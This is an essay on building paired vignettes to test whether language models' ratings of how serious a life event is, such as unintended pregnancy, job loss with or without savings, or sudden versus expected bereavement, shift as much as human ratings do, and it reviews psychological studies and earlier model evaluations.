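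Most unintended births are of the milder kind, mistimed rather than unwanted. Baydar's *Consequences for Children of Their Birth Planning Status* used a national American survey that covered 1,327 children under two in 1986. Of these, 61% were wanted, 34% mistimed and 5% unwanted, so about seven in eight of the unintended births were mistimed. The proportion is probably different among pregnancies, because a survey of living children misses every pregnancy that ended in abortion. About half of unintended pregnancies in the United States ended in abortion, according to the National Academies' *Consequences of Unintended Pregnancy*.

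The definition also refers to the woman's attitude at conception, whereas "an unwanted pregnancy" in ordinary English usually describes how she feels now. The two wordings therefore test different things, since a woman who never meant to have a child may be delighted a week after learning she is pregnant.

| Wording in the second description | What the reader learns | What the shift mainly measures |
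|---|---|---|
| "She had not been trying to get pregnant" | There was no plan | The effect of surprise, plus a guess about whether she is pleased |
| "She wanted a child, but not for another four years" | The timing is wrong | The effect of bad timing |
| "She had decided never to have a child" | The pregnancy conflicts with a settled wish | The effect of not wanting a child |
| "She is upset to be pregnant" | How she feels now | Whether the rater repeats a reaction that the text has already given |

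A model might give the first three the same rating because writers often use the labels interchangeably. People would probably rate the mistimed pregnancy somewhere between the wanted and the unwanted one, but that is a guess until someone collects the ratings. Testing all three levels gives two shifts, from wanted to mistimed and from mistimed to unwanted. A model could get the total shift from wanted to unwanted right and still put nearly all of it in the wrong step.

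The description of the wanted pregnancy needs to be just as precise. "Planned" covers both a woman who conceived in the first month and one who had hoped to be pregnant years earlier. If the description is of the long-awaited pregnancy, the change in rating includes the effect of relief that the wait is over as well as the effect of wanting a child.

### What pregnant women report

Evidence from women themselves mostly concerns stress and symptoms of depression, not how serious they consider the pregnancy. For *Relationships between psychosocial stressors among pregnant women in San Francisco*, Eick, Goin and colleagues (2020) interviewed 510 women in the second trimester, recruited between 2014 and 2018. They asked each woman how she had felt about becoming pregnant, and classed the pregnancy as unplanned if she had wanted to be pregnant later or had not wanted to be pregnant at that time.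 These 139 women (27%) could therefore include both women who had wanted to become pregnant a year later and women who had never wanted a baby.

The researchers then used path analysis, a set of linked regressions, to relate eight stressors to the women's responses. One response was a depression score from 0 to 30. The women averaged 7.3, with a standard deviation of 5.2. Women who often felt discriminated against scored 3.76 points higher, and women without reliable access to food scored 2.67 points higher, which is about half a standard deviation. Job strain added 1.63 points and caring for an ill relative added 1.48. The paper's abstract links these four stressors to more depressive symptoms. Unplanned pregnancy was also one of the eight, but the abstract does not link it to more symptoms.

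An unplanned pregnancy may still affect mood despite this result, and Eick and colleagues cite earlier work that associated it with more stress and depression. One possible explanation for the difference is that unplanned pregnancies often coincide with other difficulties, so adjusting for those difficulties would weaken the association with the pregnancy itself. The sample also leaves out women who ended their pregnancies before the second trimester, probably including many for whom the pregnancy was most unwelcome. And because the women described their original wishes months later, some who were depressed may have remembered wanting the pregnancy less than they had.

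In *Pregnancy Decision Making*, Cohan, Dunkel-Schetter and Lydon (1993) avoided relying on women's memories by interviewing them at a clinic in southern California before they took a pregnancy test. Of the 87 women in the analysis, 70 (81%) said that a pregnancy would be unintended. The researchers reinterviewed the 33 who turned out to be pregnant a day after the result and about four weeks after that. By then, 21 had chosen abortion and 12 were continuing the pregnancy.

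The time around the test was stressful for the women who chose abortion. Four weeks later, their negative feelings had subsided and did not differ from those of the women who were continuing their pregnancies. The comparison is weak, though, because groups of 21 and 12 give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation. It also groups the women by their decision, not by whether the pregnancy was wanted. Still, distress may subside within weeks, so a rating question should state the period it covers. "How serious is this for her today?" may get a much higher number than "How serious will this be for her over the next year?"

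Their data also show that women can decide to have a child after a pregnancy they hardly intended. The 33 pregnant women rated how much they had intended the pregnancy from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), and the average was 1.42. Even if all 21 women who chose abortion answered 1, the 12 who continued would have averaged only about 2.2. So most of the women who continued had hardly intended to get pregnant. A model that takes "unintended" to mean that the woman doesn't want the baby would be wrong about many of them.

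None of these figures can replace a measurement of how much people's ratings change with the circumstances. A depression score reflects everything in a woman's life, and these studies compare different women whose lives differ in many ways. The studies do give some reason to expect that the surrounding circumstances matter a great deal, which is a problem for descriptions that only call the pregnancy "unwanted".

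### A pair that changes only the wish

A search in October 2026 found no published study of how language models rate or respond to an unintended pregnancy. Anyone who runs one will have to decide how much of the woman's situation to describe, because a reader may infer from the word "unwanted" that she is very young, that her partner has left, that she is short of money, that the pregnancy endangers her health, or that she cannot get an abortion.

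These guesses are not unreasonable. Cohan and colleagues list age, money, marital status, health, religious beliefs and plans for education and work among the things women consider when they decide about an unintended pregnancy. Two-thirds of the women in their own sample were single and had never married. But if people infer an absent partner and a model does not, their shifts will differ even if both judge the woman's wish in the same way. The description should therefore state the other circumstances:

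> Joanne is 34, healthy and in a secure job. She gets on well with her partner, and they have one child and enough money and space for another. He has always said he would be happy with one child or two. Last year Joanne decided to have a second child. She has just found out that she is six weeks pregnant. Any medical care she chooses is free and close to home.

In the second description, "decided to have" becomes "decided against having". The two versions are the same length, and neither describes how Joanne feels about the result. For a mistimed pregnancy, the sentence can be that she decided to have a second child at 38.

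The partner is indifferent in both descriptions so that his wishes don't change along with Joanne's. If the text said that the couple had decided together, the second description would also give Joanne a partner who didn't want the baby, which is listed as a separate stressful event in Eick and colleagues' questionnaire.

Access to care is harder to neutralise, even with identical wording, because being able to get an abortion makes little difference to a woman who wants the baby but may matter greatly to one who does not. Fixing access at "free and close to home" will probably produce a smaller shift in ratings than fixing it at "unavailable". Neither shift is the correct one, so researchers should report which level of access they used and preferably test both.

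The text also leaves open whether Joanne will continue the pregnancy. Most readers of the first description will assume that she will, while some readers of the second will imagine that she has an abortion and others that she has a child she had decided not to have. Adding "She intends to continue the pregnancy" to both versions would settle this, but in the second it would also hint that she has come to accept the pregnancy.

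People may disagree sharply about the second description, partly because they disagree about abortion. If half rate it 20 and half rate it 80, the mean is 50, and a model that always answered 50 would match the mean without resembling any of the raters. Comparisons with the human ratings should therefore include their spread as well as their mean.

A bare version, stating only that Joanne is pregnant and that the pregnancy is wanted or unwanted, would also be useful. Suppose that people's ratings and the model's both shift by 55 points on the bare version, but on the full version people's shift by 30 and the model's by 50. Testing only the bare version would then miss an overcorrection of 20 points, perhaps caused by the model giving too little weight to Joanne's secure job, supportive partner and access to care.

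## Job loss with and without savings

Almost anyone would say that losing a job is worse without savings, so how much a model's rating changes is more informative than the direction of the change. Savings can replace wages for a while but not the other things a job provides, so they should lower the rating, but not to near zero. How much they should lower it depends on how much of the harm comes from the lost wages.

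### What people lose besides the money

Meta-analyses, including Paul and Moser (2009), find that unemployment goes with worse mental health. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) review this literature and conclude that unemployment is a cause of the harm. They base this partly on evidence that people also fare worse after mass layoffs and plant closures, which have little to do with any one worker's state of mind. The harm goes beyond the effect of lower income and grows as unemployment continues. It appears mainly in how people evaluate their lives as a whole. Unemployed people may be in nearly the same mood from day to day as people with jobs, since they have more free time and many people don't enjoy work.

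Psychologists have disagreed about the reason. Marie Jahoda thought that unemployed people suffer mostly because they lose the unintended benefits of work, such as a structure for the day, status and a purpose shared with others. David Fryer thought that lost income did most of the damage, because people under financial strain cannot plan ahead. Chan and colleagues describe a study of unemployed Australians that compared the two theories. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of wellbeing, but status, structured time and shared purpose also predicted it. (The study measured everything at one point in time, so low wellbeing may also have made people feel more strained.)

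In a German study that Chan and colleagues cite, unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and counted as retired, although their income and daily routine had barely changed. This is the clearest sign that social standing matters, and savings can't give an unemployed 41-year-old the standing of a retiree.

### Whether wealth softens the fall

In *Buffering effects for negative life events*, Kuhn and Brulé tested whether life satisfaction fell less after a job loss for people who ranked higher in household wealth. They used a Swiss survey that interviews the same people every year, in which participants rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Between 1999 and 2016, 1,111 participants went from work to unemployment, for a total of 1,288 job losses. Kuhn and Brulé compared each person's ratings after the job loss with their rating two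 years before it. The wealth analysis covers 884 people.

| Time since the job loss | Change at the bottom of the wealth ranking | Change at the top | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | −0.45 | −0.57 | −0.12 (−0.52 to 0.28) |
| 1 to 2 years | −0.44 | −0.38 | 0.05 (−0.54 to 0.65) |
| 2 to 3 years | −0.27 | −0.63 | −0.36 (−1.08 to 0.36) |

(The second row doesn't quite add up because of rounding. The intervals follow from the published standard errors.)

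A positive difference would mean that wealth softened the fall, but none of the three differs clearly from zero. Household income made no significant difference either. However, the intervals are wide enough that wealth could have prevented up to 0.28 points of the 0.45-point fall in the first year. In the second year, the data are compatible even with complete protection. Kuhn and Brulé therefore did not find buffering, but their results don't rule it out.

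The measure of wealth is also a poor match for savings. It includes the value of a home, which the owner can't spend without selling it or borrowing against it. The survey recorded wealth only in 2012 and 2016, often after the job loss, so someone who had already used up their savings could count as having been poor all along. The later comparisons also include only people who stayed unemployed.

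American studies are more likely to show an effect of money, because the government there replaces less of the lost income. Ettman, Adam and colleagues (2022) reviewed research up to July 2020 in *Wealth and depression* and found four studies that followed people through a job loss. All four measured symptoms of depression with questionnaires.

| People studied | Measure of money | Result |
|---|---|---|
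| 3,555 American workers aged 51 to 61 | Assets other than the home, above or below a median of $38,000 | Job loss went with more symptoms four and six years later, but only below the median |
| 15,055 workers aged 50 to 64 in the US and Europe | All household wealth minus debts | Wealth weakened the effect of job loss in the US but not in Europe |
| 8,029 American adults aged 17 to 65 | Total assets | Wealth predicted later symptoms in white but not African-American adults |
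| 1,510 American adults aged 25 or older | Financial assets above or below $50,000 | Wealth made no significant difference after job loss |

Ettman and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that wealth protected people against depression after stressors such as job loss. This overstates the four results, because one is clearly positive, two are positive only for some groups, and one is null. The clearly positive result also rests on only 231 workers who had lost a job, out of 3,555, according to *Preventing depression in high-income countries*, a later systematic review.

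In *Job loss, wealth and depression during the Great Recession*, Riumallo-Herl, Basu and colleagues (2014) found that job loss raised depression scores by 4.8% in the US and 3.4% in Europe, with intervals that overlap almost entirely. However, Chan and colleagues report that among workers whose plant had closed, the rise was almost four times as large in the US as in Europe. In *Stronger welfare policies meant that older workers who lost their jobs*, Riumallo-Herl attributes the difference to Europe's unemployment benefits, which were generous enough that people did not have to draw on their own wealth. This seems plausible, and Kuhn and Brulé offer a similar explanation for their Swiss result, but the US and Europe differ in many other ways, including attitudes to work.

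Some studies fit neither picture. *Preventing depression in high-income countries* includes a Belgian panel of 11,909 adults in which growing financial strain was associated with more depression but becoming unemployed was not. It also includes an American study of 6,867 older adults that found no association between losing a job through a business closure and depressive symptoms. The Belgian result would make sense if unemployment harms people mostly by making them poorer, because an analysis that includes both unemployment and financial strain would then attribute the harm to the strain. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the German retirees, whose satisfaction rose while their income stayed the same.

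Savings probably make a job loss less serious where benefits are low, but may do very little where benefits are high. A model that changes its rating by the same amount when Maria has savings, whether she lives in Zurich or Houston, may therefore be wrong about one of the two cases.

### What observers expect

All of these results come from people who experienced the job loss themselves. Like the studies of pregnant women, they compare people whose lives differ in many ways, so they can't show how much human ratings would change between paired descriptions. A search in October 2026 found no published study in which observers rated job losses described with different finances, so it is unknown whether observers expect more relief from money than unemployed people report.

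There is some reason to think observers would rate job loss as less serious when the person has savings. In a three-sentence description, the savings are one of the few facts given, and the empty weekday mornings are not mentioned. Kuhn and Brulé note that money could conceivably make unemployment less stressful, though they did not find this. But observers don't think only about money. In a US poll cited by Chan and colleagues, 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

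If observers do overestimate how much savings help, a model that matches their shift might treat an unemployed man with large savings as if he had no real problem. It would be useful to ask people who have been unemployed to rate the same pair of descriptions, and to report their shift separately.

### Six months of expenses

"Some savings" could mean £500 to one reader and £50,000 to another. "Six months of expenses" is better because readers can compare it with the time it will take to find a new job. It would easily cover a three-month search but not a year-long one. A description that gives only the savings leaves readers to guess how long the search will take. If people guess a short search and a model guesses a long one, their ratings will shift by different amounts even if they value savings in the same way.

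Stating the length of the search also allows a stricter test, in which the researcher keeps the savings at six months and changes the expected search from three months to twelve. A rater who works out whether the money will last should rate the job loss as more serious when the search is longer, while one who reacts only to the mention of savings will give both cases the same rating.

Savings also suggest things about the person. Someone with two years of living costs in the bank is likely to be older, better paid or more careful with money than someone with two weeks' worth. These guesses need not all push the rating in the same direction. In the study of 1,510 Americans, people with more education had a lower risk of depression after losing a job, but people from more prestigious occupations had a higher one. A reader who infers from the savings that Maria had a prestigious job might think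 that she has further to fall, which would cancel some of the relief. Stating her age, job and pay removes most of these guesses, and letting the money come from luck removes the suggestion of prudence:

> Maria is 41, rents a flat and lives alone. She worked at a packaging firm for 12 years on average pay. Last week the firm closed and everyone there lost their job. Unemployment benefit will cover half of her rent and bills. People in her line of work usually take about six months to find a similar job. Last year she won some money in a lottery, and what is left would cover the other half of her rent and bills for two years.

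In the second description, "two years" becomes "two weeks". Both descriptions include the benefit because evidence from Europe suggests that it may determine how much the savings matter. If a researcher ran the pair again with a benefit that covers nearly everything, the shift should shrink. The closure makes readers less likely to blame Maria for losing her job. It also means that her colleagues are out of work, which may make the loss somewhat easier to bear. Chan and colleagues cite a British study in which unemployment did less harm to people whose partners were also unemployed, or whose households or regions had high unemployment.

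Having little money is bad whether or not a person loses a job, so part of the shift in ratings may reflect Maria's poverty rather than the job loss. Kuhn and Brulé make the same distinction between the general benefit of a resource and its power to reduce the harm of a particular event. A second pair of cases, in which the firm stays open and Maria keeps her job, can separate the two. Suppose people rate the difficulty of her situation after the job loss at 50 when she has money for two years and 80 when she has money for two weeks, a shift of 30. If they rate it at 10 and 25 when she keeps her job, a shift of 15, then only half of the original shift comes from savings making the job loss easier to bear. Asking "How serious is losing this job for her?" should reduce the problem, but raters may still count her general poverty.

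### The weight models give to work and income

The closest evidence about models concerns predictions of life satisfaction, not ratings of how serious a job loss is. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) turned survey answers from 1,000 people in each of 64 countries into profiles. Each profile listed the person's age, health, employment, place on a ten-step income scale and dozens of other facts. Four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) predicted each person's life satisfaction from the profile.

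The researchers then ran the same regression on people's actual answers and on each model's predictions to see how much weight each fact carried. Unemployment carried a larger penalty in all four models' predictions than in the survey answers. Predicted satisfaction also rose less from the bottom of the income scale to the top than people's reported satisfaction did. The paper plots these weights without printing the numbers, so it doesn't state how many times too large the unemployment penalty was.

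The models' error on income also varied by country. People's satisfaction rose more steeply with income in less developed countries, but the models predicted nearly the same slope everywhere, so they gave income too little weight in poorer countries and too much in richer ones. The circumstance they failed to adjust for here was the person's country rather than their savings.

Maria has lost her job in both descriptions, so if a model simply adds up the effects of the facts it reads, overreacting to job loss would raise both ratings equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. The weak effect of income is more relevant, since a model that gives money too little weight would presumably also change its rating too little when the savings run out. But income is not the same as savings, and the regressions give unemployment the same weight at every level of income, so they can't show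 whether the models treat job loss as less harmful for people with more money.

Predicting the satisfaction of 64,000 different people is also not a paired test. The unemployed people in the survey differed from the employed ones in many ways, and the regression could adjust only for the differences the survey recorded. The survey did not record, for example, how long each person had been out of work. The models are also small or mid-sized and date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may give these facts different weight.

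A researcher could easily turn the profiles into pairs by adding a line about savings to one unemployed person's profile, then changing only that line and asking the model again. This would measure how much the model's rating shifts, but the survey has no equivalent measure for people, so people would still have to rate the same two profiles.

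## Sudden death and death after a long illness

It is not obvious whether a sudden death or a death after a long illness should get the higher rating, unlike in the pairs about pregnancy and job loss. Most people would probably guess that a sudden death is harder on the survivor, because there is no time to prepare or say goodbye, but a long illness can mean years of dread and nursing that may leave a widow exhausted. The scale also leaves little room for a sudden death to score higher. Wallace and colleagues' raters gave the death of a spouse or life partner an average of 86.8 out of 100 without being told how it happened, so a sudden death can score at most 13 points more than that.

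### Widowed people with and without warning

Carr, House and Wortman (2001) used data from an American study that interviewed 1,532 married people aged 65 and over in 1987 and 1988 and later followed up those who were widowed. Among 210 widowed people, advance warning of the death made no difference to depression, anger, shock or overall grief 6 or 18 months afterwards. But people who had had a long warning were more anxious at both interviews, and those whose spouse had died suddenly had more intrusive thoughts at six months, though not at 18. After a sudden death, women yearned for their husbands slightly more and men yearned for their wives less.

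These results don't rule out a modest difference. Even with two equal groups of 105 people each, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.4 standard deviations. The first interview after the death also took place six months later, so the study can't show whether sudden deaths are worse in the first few weeks.

*Predictors of Prolonged Grief Disorder in a German Representative Population Sample* (Doering, Barke and colleagues, 2022), a larger study, did find a difference. It analysed answers from 811 people who had lost someone close at least six months earlier, and on average more than nine years earlier. Participants said whether they had perceived the death as expected or unexpected, and rated 11 symptoms of grief from 1 to 5. The average total was 20.4 after an unexpected death and 16.8 after an expected one, a difference of 0.44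 standard deviations. (The paper gives 121 as the highest possible total, but 11 ratings of up to 5 can total at most 55.) Adjusting for age, gender, time since the death and relationship to the dead person only reduced the difference from 3.6 points to 3.4.

However, the participants were describing deaths from long ago, and as Doering and colleagues acknowledge, someone who is still grieving intensely may remember a death as more unexpected than it seemed at the time. The researchers also didn't ask about the cause of death, so the unexpected deaths presumably include accidents and suicides.

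Einiö, Metsä-Simola and colleagues (2021), in *Does the suddenness matter?*, avoided both problems by using Finnish registers and studying only people whose spouse had died of a stroke. They counted the death as expected if the spouse had been in hospital for a stroke or a similar condition at least 30 days earlier (1,636 cases), and as sudden otherwise (1,820 cases). They checked whether the surviving spouse bought antidepressants in each six-month period around the death. The table gives some of the percentages who did, adjusted for sex, age and calendar year.

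| Period | Expected death | Sudden death |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 36 months before | 10.4% | 9.0% |
| Last 6 months before | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| First 6 months after | 13.2% | 13.8% |
| 12 to 18 months after | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| 30 to 36 months after | 10.5% | 9.3% |

In the first six months after the death, the two groups were almost equally likely to buy antidepressants. But use had risen by 4.7 percentage points from the previous six months in the sudden group, and by only 1.4 points in the expected group, which had started higher. Suddenness therefore appears to matter a good deal if researchers compare changes in use, but hardly at all if they compare levels after the death. Einiö and colleagues suggest that this may explain why earlier studies disagree.

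The evidence that antidepressant use rises more after a sudden death than after an expected one is not strong. In a second analysis, which compared people only with their earlier selves, use rose by 6.3 points after a sudden death and 1.9 points after an expected one, relative to three years before. The difference is 4.4 points, but the published intervals imply a margin of error of about 6.5 points. Hospital records are also an imperfect guide to what people expected, since a woman whose husband recovered from a stroke years ago may not expect another one to kill him.

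### Grief that starts before the death

Whether to compare levels of distress or changes in it depends partly on whether distress in the last months before a death counts as part of the death's effect. Bassoli, Eibich and Zai (2025), in *The Mental Health Consequences of Spousal Bereavement*, argue that it should count if the person is distressed because they expect their spouse to die. In that case, a comparison that starts just before the death would understate the effect of an expected death.

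Several studies have found that distress can begin before a death. Carnelley, Wortman and Kessler (1999) followed women through widowhood and found that those whose husbands were already ill were more depressed before the death and did not become significantly more so after it. Siflinger (2017), in *The effect of widowhood on mental health*, found that anticipation strongly affected depression among Americans. *Death of parent, sibling, spouse, and child in a Swedish national sample* shows rates of psychiatric disorder rising before a relative's death, particularly a spouse's. Stress reactions and depression did not rise before the accidental death of a child, which fits the idea that knowing a death is coming, or caring for the dying person, causes the rise before other deaths.

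But Bassoli and colleagues found no significant rise in depressive symptoms before the death among 6,739 bereaved people in 28 European countries. Afterwards, they had up to 1.5 more symptoms out of 12, and returned to their earlier level within three years. The study averaged over all deaths, about a fifth of which followed less than a month of illness, and its interviews were about two years apart, so it could easily have missed a short rise before expected deaths.

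People who have been caring for someone with dementia may even feel better after the death. Schulz, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2003), in *End-of-Life Care and the Effects of Bereavement on Family Caregivers*, studied 217 such carers, half of whom had spent at least 46 hours a week helping with daily activities. The carers' depressive symptoms fell by a clinically significant amount within three months of the death, and a year after it were substantially lower than during the caring. The death was a relief to 72% of the carers, and over 90% believed it was a relief to the patient.

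Carers can feel relieved by a death and still feel the loss deeply. In *Caregiver's burden at the end of life of their loved one*, a study based on repeated interviews with working carers, seven of them lost the person they cared for. Most felt both sad and relieved, while some were worn out and struggled with grief. *Trajectories of negative and positive experiences of caregiving for older adults* describes researchers' theories for each outcome. In one, the end of caring removes a source of stress and the carer recovers. In the other, years of caring have used up the carer's ability to cope, which makes bereavement harder.

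A carer could therefore truthfully say that her husband's death was a relief and that it was the worst thing that ever happened to her. "How serious is his death for her?" seems to be about the loss, while "How much worse is her life than it was a month ago?" is about the change. A model could rate the sudden death far higher than the death after a long illness on the second question but not on the first. As with pregnancy, the question should also state the period it covers, since the groups in Finland had converged again by the third year.

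### Suddenness, violence and age

Studies of unexpected death often report much larger effects, but they tend to measure several things at once. *The Burden of Loss* (2014) analysed interviews with 27,534 American adults, about half of whom had unexpectedly lost someone very close. In every age group, people were more likely to develop post-traumatic stress disorder for the first time in the years when they first had such a loss. The odds were about 4 times as high at ages 10 to 14 and 37 times as high at 60 to 64. Among people who had been through a traumatic experience, 31% said their worst was an unexpected death.

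Even so, these figures don't show that a sudden death is worse than an expected one. The comparison group is everyone who did not lose someone unexpectedly at that age, and most of them had presumably not been bereaved at all. The survey question also gave accidents, murder, suicide and fatal heart attacks as examples of unexpected death. And the paper does not list expected deaths among the experiences people could name as their worst.

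Violence may explain much of the effect. In *Prevalence and Co-Occurrence of Psychiatric Conditions Among Bereaved Adults*, people who had lost someone to homicide, suicide, an overdose or a car crash were twice as likely to screen positive for prolonged grief, post-traumatic stress and depression as people bereaved by natural causes. But young people account for a disproportionate share of violent deaths, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of violence from that of the age of the person who died. Violent deaths also aren't always unexpected. Doering and colleagues cite a study in which 46% of people bereaved by suicide had expected the death, and another in which 28% of natural deaths were unexpected.

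The survivor's age and sex matter too. Bassoli and colleagues found up to four additional depressive symptoms among men widowed in their fifties and no significant effect among men over 80. Among women, they found no significant effect in the fifties but over 2.5 additional symptoms after 80. They interpret the result for men as a sign that unexpected deaths are particularly hard on them, but Carr and colleagues found that men yearned less after a sudden death. A test that describes only widows therefore can't show whether a model's ratings are right for widowers.

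The effect of suddenness is also hard to separate from that of the relationship. In Doering and colleagues' regression, people who had lost a friend scored 1.7 points higher for grief than people who had lost a parent. The difference fell to 0.3 points when the regression included unexpectedness, presumably because friends' deaths were more often unexpected. A model might likewise infer from "sudden" that the person who died was younger, or had a different relationship to the bereaved, unless the description rules this out.

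Finally, even a short illness can give some warning. Einiö and colleagues describe a study by Elwert and Christakis of Americans whose spouse had died of a fast-moving cancer. The survivors' own risk of dying was not particularly high compared with people whose spouse had died of other causes. Elwert and Christakis suggested that knowing the death is inevitable protects the survivor more than the length of the illness does. If so, a month's warning might protect the survivor nearly as much as a year's.

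### Changing only what the family knew

"Her husband died suddenly" and "her husband died after a long illness" differ in too many ways to make a good pair. The second suggests caring, pain and perhaps an older man. It also suggests that he had little time left anyway, while the first suggests that he lost many years of healthy life. One way around this is to give both men the same fatal condition and change only when the family found out:

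> Ruth is 68. She and Alan, who was 70, had been happily married for 40 years. She has enough money, and their two grown-up children live nearby. Last week Alan died in his sleep of a rare heart condition that no treatment could have slowed. He had felt well and needed no care up to his last day. A year before he died, doctors had found the condition and told the family that it was always fatal.

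The second description changes "a year before he died" to "a day after he died". In both, Alan loses the same number of years, nobody makes a mistake, and Ruth never has to nurse him. The year of warning also has consequences of its own, such as the chance to say goodbye and a year of dread.

To be this precise, the two descriptions have to leave out a long illness. A third version can add one, in which Alan was ill for that last year and Ruth cared for him day and night. Suppose that people rate Ruth's loss at 85 with warning, 90 without warning, and 91 with warning and a year of nursing. A researcher who compared only the sudden death with the long illness would find a difference of 1 point and might conclude that people ignore how someone dies, when in fact the warning lowered the rating by 5 points and the nursing raised it by 6.

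### Whose ratings to match

As with the other pairs, a search in October 2026 found no published study that asked both language models and people about these two deaths. There is also little evidence on what observers expect. Carr and colleagues refer to a "widespread belief" that grief is more severe after a sudden death, but they don't say how large the expected difference is. In *Widowhood*, the University of Michigan's account of the research for the public, Carr says that a sudden death is not necessarily harder for older people than a slow one.

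Suppose observers rate Ruth's loss 8 points higher when there was no warning, but widowed people rate their own losses only 1 point higher after a sudden death. A model whose ratings rise by 7 points would be within 1 point of the observers' shift but 6 points above the widowed people's. It would be good at predicting how readers react to a story about Ruth, but it might be worse at talking to a man who nursed his wife for four years, because it could treat his loss as easier than a sudden one.

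Observers are not necessarily wrong, though. The studies of bereaved people measured symptoms and medication rather than ratings of seriousness, and their results conflict. Observers may also be thinking of the first days after the death, which Carr and colleagues did not measure. A fairer comparison would have people widowed suddenly and people widowed after a long illness rate their own loss on the observers' scale, once for the first month and once for the second year.

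### When both ratings are 90

If a model rates both of Ruth's losses at 90, it may treat them as equally serious, or it may have no higher rating left to give the worse one. Checking for ratings of 100 won't always reveal this limit, because a model could treat 90 as its highest normal rating. Using a scale with more steps isn't enough to remove the limit, because the model could rate both losses at 900 out of 1,000.

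The scale needs room above the death of a spouse. A researcher could tell every rater that 50 stands for losing a spouse in unspecified circumstances and 100 for an event twice as serious. Raters could then give Ruth's loss 47 with warning and 56 without. Alternatively, the person who dies could be someone less close to Ruth, such as a cousin, so that ratings on the ordinary scale start lower, but warning may matter less when a cousin dies.

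The researcher can also show the model both descriptions together and ask which loss is more serious. If the model picks the sudden death in 190 of 200 runs, with each description coming first in half of them, it distinguishes between the two, and the equal ratings came from the scale. An even split is harder to interpret because a model that always picks the first description would also produce one, so the researcher has to look at the results for each order separately.

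A forced choice shows which death is judged more serious, but not by how much. A model could pick the same death every time even if its ratings of the two differ by only half a point. An even split among people may also reflect strong disagreement rather than a belief that the losses are equal, so "equally serious" should be one of the answers. Measuring the size of the difference still requires separate ratings on the wider scale. If people's ratings of the two deaths on that scale reliably differ by no more than the chosen tolerance, a model that rates the deaths equally is right.

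## Where models change their judgements too little

A model that gives both of Ruth's losses the same rating may be right, because people might do so too. Several studies have found clearer failures, in which people's answers change a lot but the models' answers hardly change. These studies asked how much control someone has in a stressful situation, how ethical an act is, or how angry a person feels, but none asked how serious an event was.

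### Stories of loss and conflict

An early test, *Investigating Large Language Models' Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory* (Yongsatianchot, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella, 2023), gave three OpenAI models the Stress and Coping Process Questionnaire, which the psychologists Perrez and Reicherts designed for people. The questionnaire has 18 short stories about "you", each in three phases. Nine describe a loss or failure, and nine describe a conflict, such as an argument with a partner.

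In one of the loss stories, a close friend unexpectedly has to move far away. You promise each other to stay in touch, but weeks pass and you hear nothing. The friendship fades, and your other relationships can't replace it. Other stories end well, because you find a substitute for what you lost or settle the conflict.

After each phase, readers answer questions about their emotions, their ways of coping and their appraisals (how they evaluate the situation). Two of the appraisals are controllability (how much they could influence what happens) and changeability (how likely the situation is to change by itself), both rated from 0 to 5. Perrez and Reicherts wrote the loss stories to offer less of both than the conflict stories. The answers of 100 adults fitted this design. They rated both appraisals higher in the conflicts than in the losses, and lower in the second phase than in the first.

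The models were text-davinci-003, ChatGPT (the version based on GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. All three gave more cheerful and less negative answers when a story ended well. They were much worse at distinguishing stories about loss from stories about conflict. GPT-4's ratings of control fell from the first phase to the second, as people's did, but were about the same for both types of story. Text-davinci-003 rated control differently for the two types, but it rated changeability at zero every time. No model reproduced the human pattern for changeability, and all three rated control lower than people did.

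Some of these failures may occur because the ratings had already reached an end of the scale. When asked how important it is to stay calm and composed, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave the maximum rating in both phases and for both types of story, so their ratings could not show a difference.

Yongsatianchot and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the stories leave out too much. A person who reads about colleagues complaining that "you" don't pull your weight can draw on years of office quarrels to think of several responses that the story doesn't mention. The models may have failed to infer how much control the situation allows, rather than knowing it and giving it too little weight. When the researchers added an explicit fact by telling ChatGPT and GPT-4 to answer as a person with depression, the ratings moved towards less control and more negative feeling. A description that states how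 long Maria's savings will last doesn't depend on this kind of inference.

The models' ratings also depended on how the questions were asked. The researchers tried all eight combinations of three choices: whether the model answered in words or only with a number, whether the instruction came before or after the story, and whether the questions came one at a time or all together. Asking them all together made the biggest difference. When the researchers did this, GPT-4's ratings of control in the conflict stories rose from the first phase to the second instead of falling.

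Only one of the eight combinations led GPT-4 to rate control higher in conflicts than in losses throughout. In that format, the questions were asked one at a time, the instruction came after the story and only a number was allowed as an answer. Even then, GPT-4's ratings of changeability didn't match people's. A researcher using that format could have reported that GPT-4 recognises the difference in control, while most of the other formats would have led to the opposite conclusion. Showing the models their own earlier answers changed very little.

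The comparison with people is also rough. The human figures average 100 people over nine stories of each type, while each model gave one nearly deterministic answer per story, so the researchers compared only the direction of the trends. All three models are several generations old, and a search in October 2026 found no repeat of the test with later ones, so the results are best read as a record of those older models.

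### Nearly the same words, another meaning

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a test with paired descriptions, because it measures how much ratings change. The researchers took 30 short descriptions of good or bad behaviour from earlier studies and changed a few words in each, sometimes just one letter, to alter the meaning. They randomly assigned 374 American adults to rate either the original or the reworded items, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

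The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and CENTAUR, a version of that Llama model with extra training on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Each model rated every item 10 times, after seeing the same instructions as the people and some examples of rated scenarios. These are some of the average ratings:

| Original act | Reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
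|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him | ... to shave him | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | ... rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | ... to kill rats | −2.78 to 1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |
| Copying a classmate's answers in an exam | ... a classmate's notes about the exam | −2.24 to −1.27 | −3.80 to −2.37 |
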